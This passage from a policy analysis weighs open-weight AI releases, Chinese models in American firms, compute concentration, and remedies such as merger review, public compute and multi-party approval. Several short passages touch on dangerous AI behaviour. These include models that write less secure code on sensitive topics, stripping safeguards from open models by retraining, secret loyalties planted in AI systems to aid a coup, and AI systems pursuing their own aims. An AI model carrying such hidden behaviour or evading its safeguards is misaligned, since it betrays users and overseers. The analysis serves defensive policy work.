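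Some developers already withhold the weights of some new models. Meta and Alibaba published the weights of many earlier models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both from spring 2026, as available only through a programming interface.

### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They compare this use with the spread of network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, because a company can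 adapt one, rename it and build it into another product. Customers learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an independent developer identified it.

They also argue that China wants this dependence. Its government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds help support loss-making developers. CNAS (2026) makes the related argument that widespread use gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing acts. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure, require a list of the models inside each product, and build up American open models.

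Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, quotes a cybersecurity expert who supports the report, and notes that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately comment. In August, Chinese experts had already called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The chairmen acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation. Their committees also accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China.

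DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with Huawei. The company had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Removing network equipment means sending engineers to thousands of sites, whereas replacing a model mostly means testing another one and adjusting the software around it.

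Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, which protects its user but also makes a dangerous release irreversible. Users still depend on developers for later versions. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If Beijing stopped their publication and nobody else filled the gap, a model six months behind the frontier would be 18 months behind a year later. Airbnb could still use it to summarise calls, but a company competing to write the best software would have to find another supplier.

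A copy also keeps any behaviour its developer trained into it. Bot Mutiny reports that independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A user can test for this and retrain the model, but without the training data it is hard to know what else to test for.

An American company that replaces a closed American model with an open Chinese one no longer depends on a supplier that could cut off its access at any time. The Chinese developer can withhold the next version, but neither it nor Beijing can take back the copy the company already has. The US government may become the more immediate threat, because it could ban the company from using that copy. DoorDash tried models from at least six Chinese developers, so it could cope if one of them stopped publishing, but the Chinese government has authority over all six.

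## Does spreading AI capability make catastrophe more or less likely?

Publishing a model's weights gives its capabilities to everyone who can run it. No one can then use exclusive access to dominate others, but more people can misuse the capabilities or cause an accident. Governments face the same trade-off when they decide how many companies may build frontier models. The safest number depends on how likely each danger is, and on whether the people who hold a capability can defend themselves against one another.

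### A model of the two risks

Call anyone who decides what a highly capable AI system does a holder. Suppose there are n equally capable holders, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe over the next ten years, whether deliberately or by accident. Suppose also that a lone holder would come to dominate everyone else with probability d, and that rivals reduce this risk to d/n. The total risk is roughly

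np + d/n

This slightly overstates the danger, because it counts a decade with two catastrophes twice. Each extra holder adds p to the first term and removes about d/n² from the second. The total is lowest when those two amounts are equal, which gives

n = √(d/p)

The table uses invented percentages.

| Holders | Misuse or accident, p = 1% | Domination, d = 30% | Total | Total if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
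| 1 | 1% | 30% | 31% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 15% | 17% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% | 11% | 6.5% |
| 6 | 6% | 5% | 11% | 5.6% |
| 17 | 17% | 1.8% | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 30% | 1% | 31% | 4% |

If p is 1%, the best number of holders is between five and six, and 30 holders are as dangerous as one. If p is 0.1%, the best number is about 17. Having twice or half the best number raises the total risk by only a quarter. But having ten times as many makes it about five times as high, and nobody knows p or d to within a factor of ten.

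Open weights can make n, the number of holders, enormous. If d, the risk of catastrophe with a single holder, is 30%, a million holders are safer than one only if each has less than about three chances in ten million of causing a catastrophe. Such a low risk is plausible for a model that can do little harm, but much less plausible for one that could help an untrained person make a weapon.

### When holders are not equal and independent

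Holders who build on the same model share its flaws. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) of "correlated and cascading failures" when a few open models underlie a large share of applications. If five holders each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5%. If half of each holder's risk instead comes from a shared flaw, the chance falls to about 3%, because the shared half counts only once. But if that flaw causes a failure, all five fail together and nobody is left to help. A flaw in an open model is also harder to repair, because a fix works only where people install it, while the host of a closed model can fix it for every user.

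Collusion makes domination more likely without making misuse less likely. If five holders form two blocs, the risk of domination rises from 6% to 15% and the total risk from 11% to 20%. A government can have the same effect without any agreement between companies, as Beijing could with the Chinese developers under its authority.

Holders also differ in capability. One way to account for this is to replace n with the equivalent number of equal holders, calculated from the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index for the five frontier developers' compute was 2,219 in December 2025, which gives a domination risk of 6.7%, close to the 6% for five equal holders. If one of four holders had 70% of the capability and the others 10% each, the risk would be 15.6%, about twice the risk with four equal holders. Compute shares would understate the danger if a small research lead compounded.

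Defence changes the result most. Suppose each of the other holders has an independent chance q of stopping an attack or accident before it becomes a catastrophe. The first term becomes

np(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 1% and q at 20%, the risk of misuse peaks at about 2% with four or five holders and falls to 0.3% with 20. Adding holders then always lowers the total. If q is zero, the original trade-off returns. It is also optimistic to assume that defenders fail independently, because an attack that defeats one will often defeat the others.

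### One Western project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson ask whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They compare the effects on racing, power concentration and information security.

A merger would remove the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety to beat one another. The gain may be modest, because regulation could also slow companies down without a merger, and rivals sometimes compete to look responsible by publishing safety research or scrutinising each other's systems. But racing has a large effect in the two-risk model. If each holder's risk rises in proportion to the number of holders, from 1% for one to 5% for each of five, the first term becomes n²p and the best number of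 holders falls to two or three.

Pooling American compute in a single project might lengthen the country's lead over China and give the project time to slow down when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, or by trying to hold the United States back, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. A single project might also be slower and less inventive, and if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause.

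Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell access to its best models, and it would probably work closely with the White House. Its designers could let many companies resell its models and could limit what the project was allowed to do. But these safeguards are policies that a sufficiently powerful project might ignore, whereas competitors restrain one another without anyone having to enforce a rule.

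A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best information security. But it would also be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power. They expect how well a project is run to matter more than the number of projects. They put the risk of AI systems causing a disaster by pursuing their own aims below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, and that racing increases it, could accept most of their analysis and still prefer one project.

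The main objection to their view of security is that a thief needs to rob only one project. If each of five has a 5% chance of losing its weights, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

A single project would be safer than five unless its greater value to thieves raised its risk above their combined risk. If one of the five is careless and has a 30% chance of being robbed, the combined risk rises to 43%, and the others cannot bring it below 30% by improving their own security. More projects with the same capability also mean more people who could leak it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could provide strong security for all of them or require it by law. That would raise the standard of the weakest project, but each of the five would still have to be almost five times as secure as a single project to give the same overall protection. The objection is weaker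 if the careless project is also behind the others, because a thief would get an older model.

### Can defence keep up?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have removed all the materials.

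Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and some people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

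Deterrence would not be enough for a technology as easy to use as the imaginary bomb. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because a few would often be enough to cause a catastrophe. His general solution is intensive policing within countries and much stronger global governance. His example of such policing is a camera and microphone that everyone must wear around the neck. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

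A government that could watch everyone would itself pose a serious risk of domination. Bostrom sets such objections aside but stresses that they may be strong. He also suggests a narrower measure for biology, where a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order and nobody else would buy the machines that make it. A closed AI model is similar, since customers get its answers but not its weights.

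Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would rather spread the means of defence. In *d/acc* (2025) he argues for speeding up technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more control. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which laboratories detect the virus quickly, people carry pocket air testers, and anyone with modern medical equipment can make a vaccine from published instructions. In his scenario the disease dies out even though only about 60% of people follow the basic advice. He points out that central authorities make mistakes too, citing the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air.

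Bostrom and Buterin agree that protective technologies should arrive before destructive ones. Buterin also accepts that decentralised societies do badly when attack is easier than defence, and that they will probably fall into conflict and then be ruled by the strongest. They disagree about whether people can keep defence ahead without central control. Bostrom thinks attack may keep its advantage in some fields however far technology advances. In the two-risk model, Buterin hopes to raise q everywhere, but Bostrom fears it will stay near zero for some weapons.

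The answer probably varies by field. A software company can repair a flaw once and send the repair to all its customers, whereas protection against a new biological virus has to reach billions of people. Even in software, faster defence has drawbacks. AI models found thousands of flaws in the months before November 2026. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, attributed that November's outages to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. This may be only part of the explanation, since Microsoft blamed its own outage on two software bugs, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months.

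### Why a release cannot be undone

OpenAI withdrew its excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, after outside testers found that it also encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and they could keep using and sharing their copies even if a website stopped hosting it.

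The developer of an open model also gives up most of its other controls. Users can remove the filters that block harmful requests, and can retrain the model to stop refusing them. The developer can't see who is using the model or close an abuser's account. Users can also weaken the model's safeguards by accident when they train it on ordinary data.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, with limited success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), even the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model resist only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of a model's training compute, and report that such filters have greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related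 to biological weapons. A similar attempt with gpt-oss did not work, so success seems to depend on the details. Filtering may also be less suitable for cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Waiting to publish a model has some value because a developer can publish it later but can't undo publication. Suppose there is a 5% chance that six months of testing would reveal a use of the model that would do $10 billion of damage, in which case the developer would keep the model closed. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $500 million, and is worthwhile if the delay costs users less than that.

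Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open models than for closed ones. Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework, publishes open models and would have to follow those limits, so it has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

### Evidence of misuse

Criminals already use open models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models are now the most common tools for creating synthetic images of child sexual abuse. People have also disabled the safeguards on thousands of open language models and designed some variants for malicious tasks. These harms are serious but smaller than the civilisation-scale catastrophes in the two-risk model.

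*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warns against treating this as evidence of safety. It is weak evidence at best, because even if the risk were 10% a year, there would be an 81% chance of two years passing without a catastrophe. Earlier open models were also less capable than the ones developers are publishing now.

To test the worst case before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports that it still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3, which the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk. That was a good reason to publish gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence that the much stronger open models of 2026 are safe. In cybersecurity,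 open models now trail closed ones by about half a year, so defenders with early access to a closed model have roughly that long to repair their systems.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that leading developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now regard a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Most people have neither the skill nor the desire to carry one out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes highly motivated attackers as a greater concern, since they could remove an open model's safeguards or study it to find weaknesses in similar closed models.

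Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-funded groups, because these models need expensive hardware and expert staff. But a server that can run Kimi K3 rents for about $72 an hour, so hardware is a weaker barrier than it seems. Expertise is harder to obtain, though a capable model may provide some of it.

Retraining can remove safeguards from closed models as well as open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models doesn't fix this weakness, because many developers let customers retrain closed models too. Researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. But the provider of a closed model can inspect the training data, ban the customer or withdraw the service. The more convincing case for openness is that it gives defenders the same independence from providers as other users, and lets them search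 for flaws without sending sensitive code to another company.

### Oversight through concentrated compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large data centres are easy to detect, chips can be counted, and the few companies that supply them can refuse to sell to a particular buyer. A government can therefore watch a small number of factories, data centres and customers to learn who is able to train a frontier model.

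Training a model across many small sites would weaken this kind of oversight. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's safety law, would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, which would need about 32 megawatts at a single site. Divided among 1,000 sites, the same run would need 29 chips and 32 kilowatts at each. Training spread that widely is less effective, and if Epoch AI's estimate of the loss holds at this scale, each site would need about 110 chips and 120 kilowatts to produce an equally good model. That is roughly the electricity use of 100 American homes, and a satellite would be unlikely to pick out such a site.

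Some oversight of a decentralised training run would still be possible, because somebody would have to buy about 110,000 chips from one of a few manufacturers, and a volunteer network that advertises for members is hard to hide. Stopping the run would be harder, because officials would have to act against hundreds of owners, perhaps in dozens of countries. So far this problem affects only smaller models, since decentralised runs remain far behind the frontier.

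Even Buterin would use the concentration of chipmaking in an emergency. He prefers to make people legally liable for harm, but if that proved insufficient, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stopped them unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The same approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could not use it to disable one country or company, but they would still have enormous influence. More generally, overseeing AI through compute lowers the risk of misuse by giving someone the means to stop it, but whoever has those means could abuse them.

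### Outages and attacks

Concentration also creates common points of failure. On 19 October 2025 a fault began in a cluster of Amazon data centres in northern Virginia. It lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to the *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts it at more than 15 hours and lists Slack and Snapchat among the services affected. In November 2026 a Microsoft outage left 450 million people without email for nearly a day, according to Deutscher. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that it lasted over 24 hours and that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the customers affected.

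Hostile governments have begun to attack data centres directly. In March 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, drones struck several Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they were punishing Amazon for supporting the American military. In July Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Six months after the March strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones (separate groups of data centres). Its Bahrain region was effectively out of service (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

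Amazon said that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Keeping their data in several places protected them, even though one company owned all the sites. This does less against a software bug, because an owner often runs the same software everywhere. To guard against bugs, customers need a second provider that doesn't depend on the first.

Suppose each of three sites has an independent 2% chance a year of a physical disaster. The chance of losing at least one is 5.9%, compared with 2% for a single site, but the chance of losing all three is only eight in a million. If the sites also share software with a 0.5% chance a year of failing everywhere, the risk of losing the whole service rises to about 0.5%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the software, so adding a fourth site with the same software would barely reduce it.

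More sites also cost more to defend. A company can post guards around one campus and perhaps persuade a government to protect it with air defences, but it can't do this for 1,000 small buildings. Extra copies of a model still make a service more reliable, because it can continue if any one copy survives. But if the weights are secret, a thief needs to reach only one copy, so each extra site adds to the risk of theft. A published model has no secret weights to steal, so its users can keep as many copies as they like without adding to that risk.

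## Which remedies limit concentrated control without scattering the hardware?

A government can leave large data centres where they are and still change who may own them, whom they must serve and who must approve how they are used. Competition law and utility-style rules limit how owners can treat rivals and customers, while public and cooperative computing projects add new owners. Other safeguards divide decisions within a facility so that no executive or official can direct it alone.

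### Mergers and exclusive deals

Merger review stops companies from buying up their rivals. American agencies look at how far a merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. If the two companies have shares of a% and b%, the increase is

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Since 2023, US antitrust agencies have presumed that a merger harms competition if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. If the market were defined as the five frontier developers' compute, OpenAI would add about 1,100 points by buying Anthropic. It would add 114 by buying a developer with a 2% share, so the agencies would presume that even this deal was harmful.

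Companies can get much of what they want without a conventional merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's 2024 deal for Inflection's staff and models counted as a merger but cleared it. In March 2025 it concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control.

Partnerships can still restrict competition. A Federal Trade Commission staff report (FTC, 2025) found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had gained rights to revenue and some influence over OpenAI and Anthropic through their deals with them, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The report imposed no remedy. The FTC also opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in late 2024, but such investigations are confidential, so it is unclear whether a case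 will follow.

A ban on exclusive deals would make it harder for the builder of a $35 billion campus to get the committed tenant it wants. A narrower rule would let an AI developer promise to rent a fixed amount of capacity, but not promise to avoid renting elsewhere. That rule would fail if the fixed amount covered everything the developer needed.

### Separating cloud from model development

A cloud company that sells its own models may gain by refusing to serve a rival developer. Let R be its yearly profit from renting to the rival, G the profit it would make if all the rival's customers moved to its own model, and D the share who would actually move. Refusing pays if

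D × G > R

If R is $1 billion and G is $3 billion, refusing is profitable once more than a third of the customers would move. Structural separation, one of the remedies that Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) propose, would bar a company from operating in both layers, so the cloud company would have no model of its own to favour. *It's Time for the Government to Regulate AI. Here's How* compares separation to the American rule that keeps banks out of commercial businesses they might favour with loans.

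Companies can evade separation, as some American railways did. In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, mainly to stop them from favouring their own coal. Some moved their mines into separate companies and kept the shares, and in 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares did not break the law.

Separation would also leave the hardware just as concentrated. If Google had to sell DeepMind, Google would still own about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and DeepMind would have to rent its compute. DeepMind would also lose funding from Google's advertising profits and might struggle to stay at the frontier. Chip designers and model developers who now work in one company would have to coordinate through contracts.

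### Easier switching and the cloud inquiries

Customers who can leave easily are harder to exploit. On 8 December 2026 the European Union designated Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure as "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act. They are the first cloud services the law covers, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026). Cloud companies had escaped the law because its usual test counts individual users, and these companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses. The European Commission used a separate power to investigate companies that don't meet the numerical thresholds. It had told both companies in June that it expected to designate them (The Brussels Times, *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns*, 2026).

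AWS and Azure have six months to comply. They must let customers move their data continuously and in real time, and switch between software services offered on their clouds. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's other rules were written for cloud services, and a third inquiry is still examining whether the law suits them. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, but the designations don't cover its cloud because the Commission investigated only the two largest cloud providers in Europe.

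Britain has moved more cautiously. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the regulator prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose rules on them. The CMA's board declined in March 2026, citing changes the companies had made (Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations*). Both had cut their fees for moving data out, but their commitments are not binding (Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation*). In October the CMA said both could do more and kept open the option of a full cloud investigation (Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026)).

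The CMA is pursuing Microsoft's business software instead. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) would give Microsoft strategic market status there, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. That status would let the CMA act on software licences that affect competition in cloud services (CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software*). American technology leaders raised a similar complaint in an October 2026 survey, saying they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees (Woollacott, 2026, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*). The survey measured customers' opinions, so it doesn't show what they would have paid elsewhere.

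These measures help ordinary businesses more than frontier developers. At $0.05 per gigabyte, moving 10 petabytes of data costs $500,000, which matters to a medium-sized company but not to a developer spending billions to rent chips. The developer stays with its cloud provider because of its contract, because its software is written for that provider's chips, and because no other provider has a million chips to spare.

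### Equal access and regulated prices

Utility-style rules limit an owner's freedom to choose its customers and prices. Narechania and Sitaraman propose equal treatment, open access and regulated rates for parts of the AI supply chain. A cloud company under such rules would publish its prices and offer them to every qualified customer, including its own model developers. It could refuse service only for listed reasons, such as unpaid bills or sanctions.

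Electricity regulators have tried requiring equal access. In 1996 FERC ordered owners of American transmission lines to carry rivals' electricity on the same terms as their own. It tightened the rules in 2007, partly because owners still had too much discretion in calculating their spare capacity. A cloud company could similarly claim that its chips were fully booked. Equal access also wouldn't create more chips, so regulators would have to decide who waits.

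A fair price for computing would be harder to set than one for electricity, because chips become outdated quickly. A regulator normally lets a utility recover its running costs and part of its investment each year, plus a return on the investment it hasn't yet recovered. For the $35 billion Indiana campus, a 10% return and $0.6 billion of electricity would justify charging about $11 billion in the first year if the equipment lasts five years, and $16 billion if it lasts three. The regulator could discourage investment by overestimating the equipment's life, or overcharge customers by underestimating it.

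Published prices can also make it easier for a few sellers to avoid competing. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete companies actually charged, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. A regulator could reduce this risk by seeing the contracts itself and publishing only standard terms.

Goldstein and Salib object that utility regulation suits an industry with a settled product. Under such regulation, the government would either set quality standards for a protected monopolist or choose among companies' promises. Experts disagree too deeply about AI's future for the government to choose well. Even if AI were a natural monopoly, they think the value of competing experiments would outweigh the waste from competition. They suggest the best response to market power might be to do nothing for now.

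Their objection is convincing for models but weaker for data centres, which they leave out of their analysis. Officials can require a cloud company to serve rival developers on equal terms without predicting which model will succeed. Such a rule could even help new developers get started, and Narechania and Sitaraman argue that regulation can benefit innovation. Strict price limits would still reduce the reward for building more capacity.

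A lighter rule would give customers notice, reasons and an appeal before a provider cut them off. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that private control most endangers people's rights when an essential service is hard to replace, its provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. An appeal would address the last two problems without setting prices, though a court might take months to decide.

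### Public compute

Public compute gives researchers an alternative to renting from commercial providers. The table compares three public programmes with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025. NAIRR is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and EuroHPC is the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating countries.

| Programme | Capacity | Who allocates it | Compared with OpenAI |
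|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, United States | About 5,000 H100-equivalents, 2024 | The National Science Foundation and its partners, after reviewing proposals | 0.3% |
| CalCompute, California | None; state law calls for a plan by 1 January 2027 | Not settled; a 14-member consortium is to design the programme | 0% |
| JUPITER, Germany, part of the EU's AI factories | About 24,000 H100-class chips, September 2025 | EuroHPC and German research centres | 1.4% |
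| One EU AI gigafactory | About 100,000 advanced chips, planned | The public-private group that builds it, with time reserved for public funders | 13% if the chips match Nvidia's B200 |

These programmes are too small to compete at the frontier. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the NAIRR pilot about 19 months even if every other project stopped. JUPITER could do it in about four months, but it also serves climate scientists and other researchers. Five gigafactories with B200s would together have about two-thirds of the compute that OpenAI was using in December 2025, but OpenAI's compute has been growing rapidly.

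Goldstein and Salib doubt that a public developer would succeed in a direct race with companies, which are already competing fiercely for chips and offering top engineers enormous salaries. Public money might replace private investment. They would support a public project with a goal that companies are unlikely to pursue. One such goal is independent testing of companies' claims, and Marciniak argues that universities need enough compute to do this without depending on those companies. Such testing takes far less hardware than training a frontier model, so even a small programme could be useful.

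### Cooperatives and alliances

A compute cooperative would belong to its users. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) draws on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. The communities whose systems lasted had clear membership, matched what people could take to what they contributed, and let members change the rules. They also monitored use, punished violations in proportion to their seriousness, and settled disputes cheaply. Such rules suit compute because a chip that one member is using is unavailable to the others.

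American farmers solved a similar problem with electricity by forming cooperatives. Only about a tenth of farms had electricity in the mid-1930s, because private utilities considered rural lines unprofitable. Federal loans financed the cooperatives, and most farms had electricity by the early 1950s. Compute is more expensive. If 100 universities formed a cooperative and each paid $10 million a year, they could rent about 57,000 H100s at $2 an hour, roughly 3% of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. They would also have to agree on how to share votes, since equal votes might drive away the largest contributors and votes based on money would give those contributors control.

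*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who supply data, including journalists, researchers and artists, bargain jointly over how developers use their work and what developers pay for it. They would gain some influence without owning hardware, but only if developers couldn't get equivalent data elsewhere. Large developers might also be able to pay more easily than small ones.

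Countries can pool compute too. In Carnegie's *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose that democracies combine their sites, electricity generation, capital and supply chains. They want to keep the most important infrastructure in democracies and build it faster than authoritarian countries can. They note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus.

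An alliance could protect its members from foreign pressure, but it wouldn't necessarily weaken the companies that own most of the chips. The United States would dominate it, because it has most of the world's AI compute and can restrict chip exports. An ally that hosted a data centre could still lose access to new chips in a dispute with the United States. To prevent that, members would need binding guarantees of supply, which an American president might refuse or later break.

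### Several suppliers for governments

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The Pentagon already does this in part. In 2021 it cancelled a single-supplier cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and the next year it chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a replacement worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 it gave AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Using several suppliers costs more, because each needs security clearance and staff have to learn several systems.

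Having several suppliers under contract is not enough if a task runs on only one of them. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude even though it had three other developers under contract. A better test is to switch suppliers during an exercise and measure how long it takes. The suppliers should also be independent, since two developers that rent from the same cloud company could fail together.

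Using multiple suppliers can make a coup harder or easier. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an automated force, and each has an independent 5% chance of building in a secret loyalty. If plotters need two of the three systems, the chance that enough are compromised is 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. But if one system is enough because the others stay passive, the chance rises to 14%. The loyal systems therefore need the ability and the authority to defend the government.

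### Dividing decisions inside a facility

Forethought's other safeguards are meant to stop insiders from misusing AI. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass security or plant a secret loyalty. Outside auditors would examine the models and the data and code used to train them. Security would have to withstand senior executives as well as outside hackers, because an executive may be able to order staff to switch off ordinary controls.

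Forethought also wants developers to disclose how they use their compute. A few broad categories would not be enough, because an executive could hide a large private project within a rounding error. One per cent of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025 was about 17,000 H100-equivalents, which could run around 35,000 brain-equivalents on the assumptions used earlier for an AI workforce. When a developer rents its chips, the provider's records can show whether the reported total is accurate, though not what the chips were doing. When a developer owns its data centres, there are no such outside records to check.

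Multi-party approval would require several people to authorise a sensitive action, such as removing a model's safeguards or starting a very large training run. The data centre's software would run the job only after receiving enough digital signatures. Suppose there are five approvers, each with an independent 10% chance of approving something harmful and a 10% chance of being unavailable to approve something legitimate.

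| Approvals needed | Chance that a harmful request passes | Chance that a legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures works well in this example only if the approvers are independent. It would achieve little if one chief executive could dismiss all five, or if an administrator could change the software that checks the signatures. The rules for launching American nuclear weapons have the same weakness, because at least two people must act to launch one but the president alone can give the order.

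Governments would also need limits. Forethought proposes that government AI should not serve partisan interests, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A public service could help a president carry out a lawful policy but refuse to search tax records for damaging information about opponents. Many cases would be less clear, and courts would have to settle them.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but thinks they would still help because no leader could remove all of them alone, and some leaders might never attempt a coup without an obvious opportunity. The safeguards would have to be in place before AI could meaningfully assist a coup. Companies have an incentive to accept them early, while nobody knows who will end up in control.

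### Comparing the remedies

The ratings below are judgements about how well each remedy would work if governments enforced it competently. "State abuse" means a government using compute against its own citizens, and "insider seizure" means an executive or official taking control of a company's or government's AI.

| Remedy | Market power | Service cut-off | State abuse | Insider seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
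| Merger review and limits on exclusive deals | Strong for future deals, weak for existing concentration | Some help, by preserving alternatives | Little effect | Little effect |
| Separating cloud from models | Strong against favouritism | Some help | Little effect | Little effect |
| Easier switching | Some help | Some help if another supplier has capacity | Little effect | Little effect |
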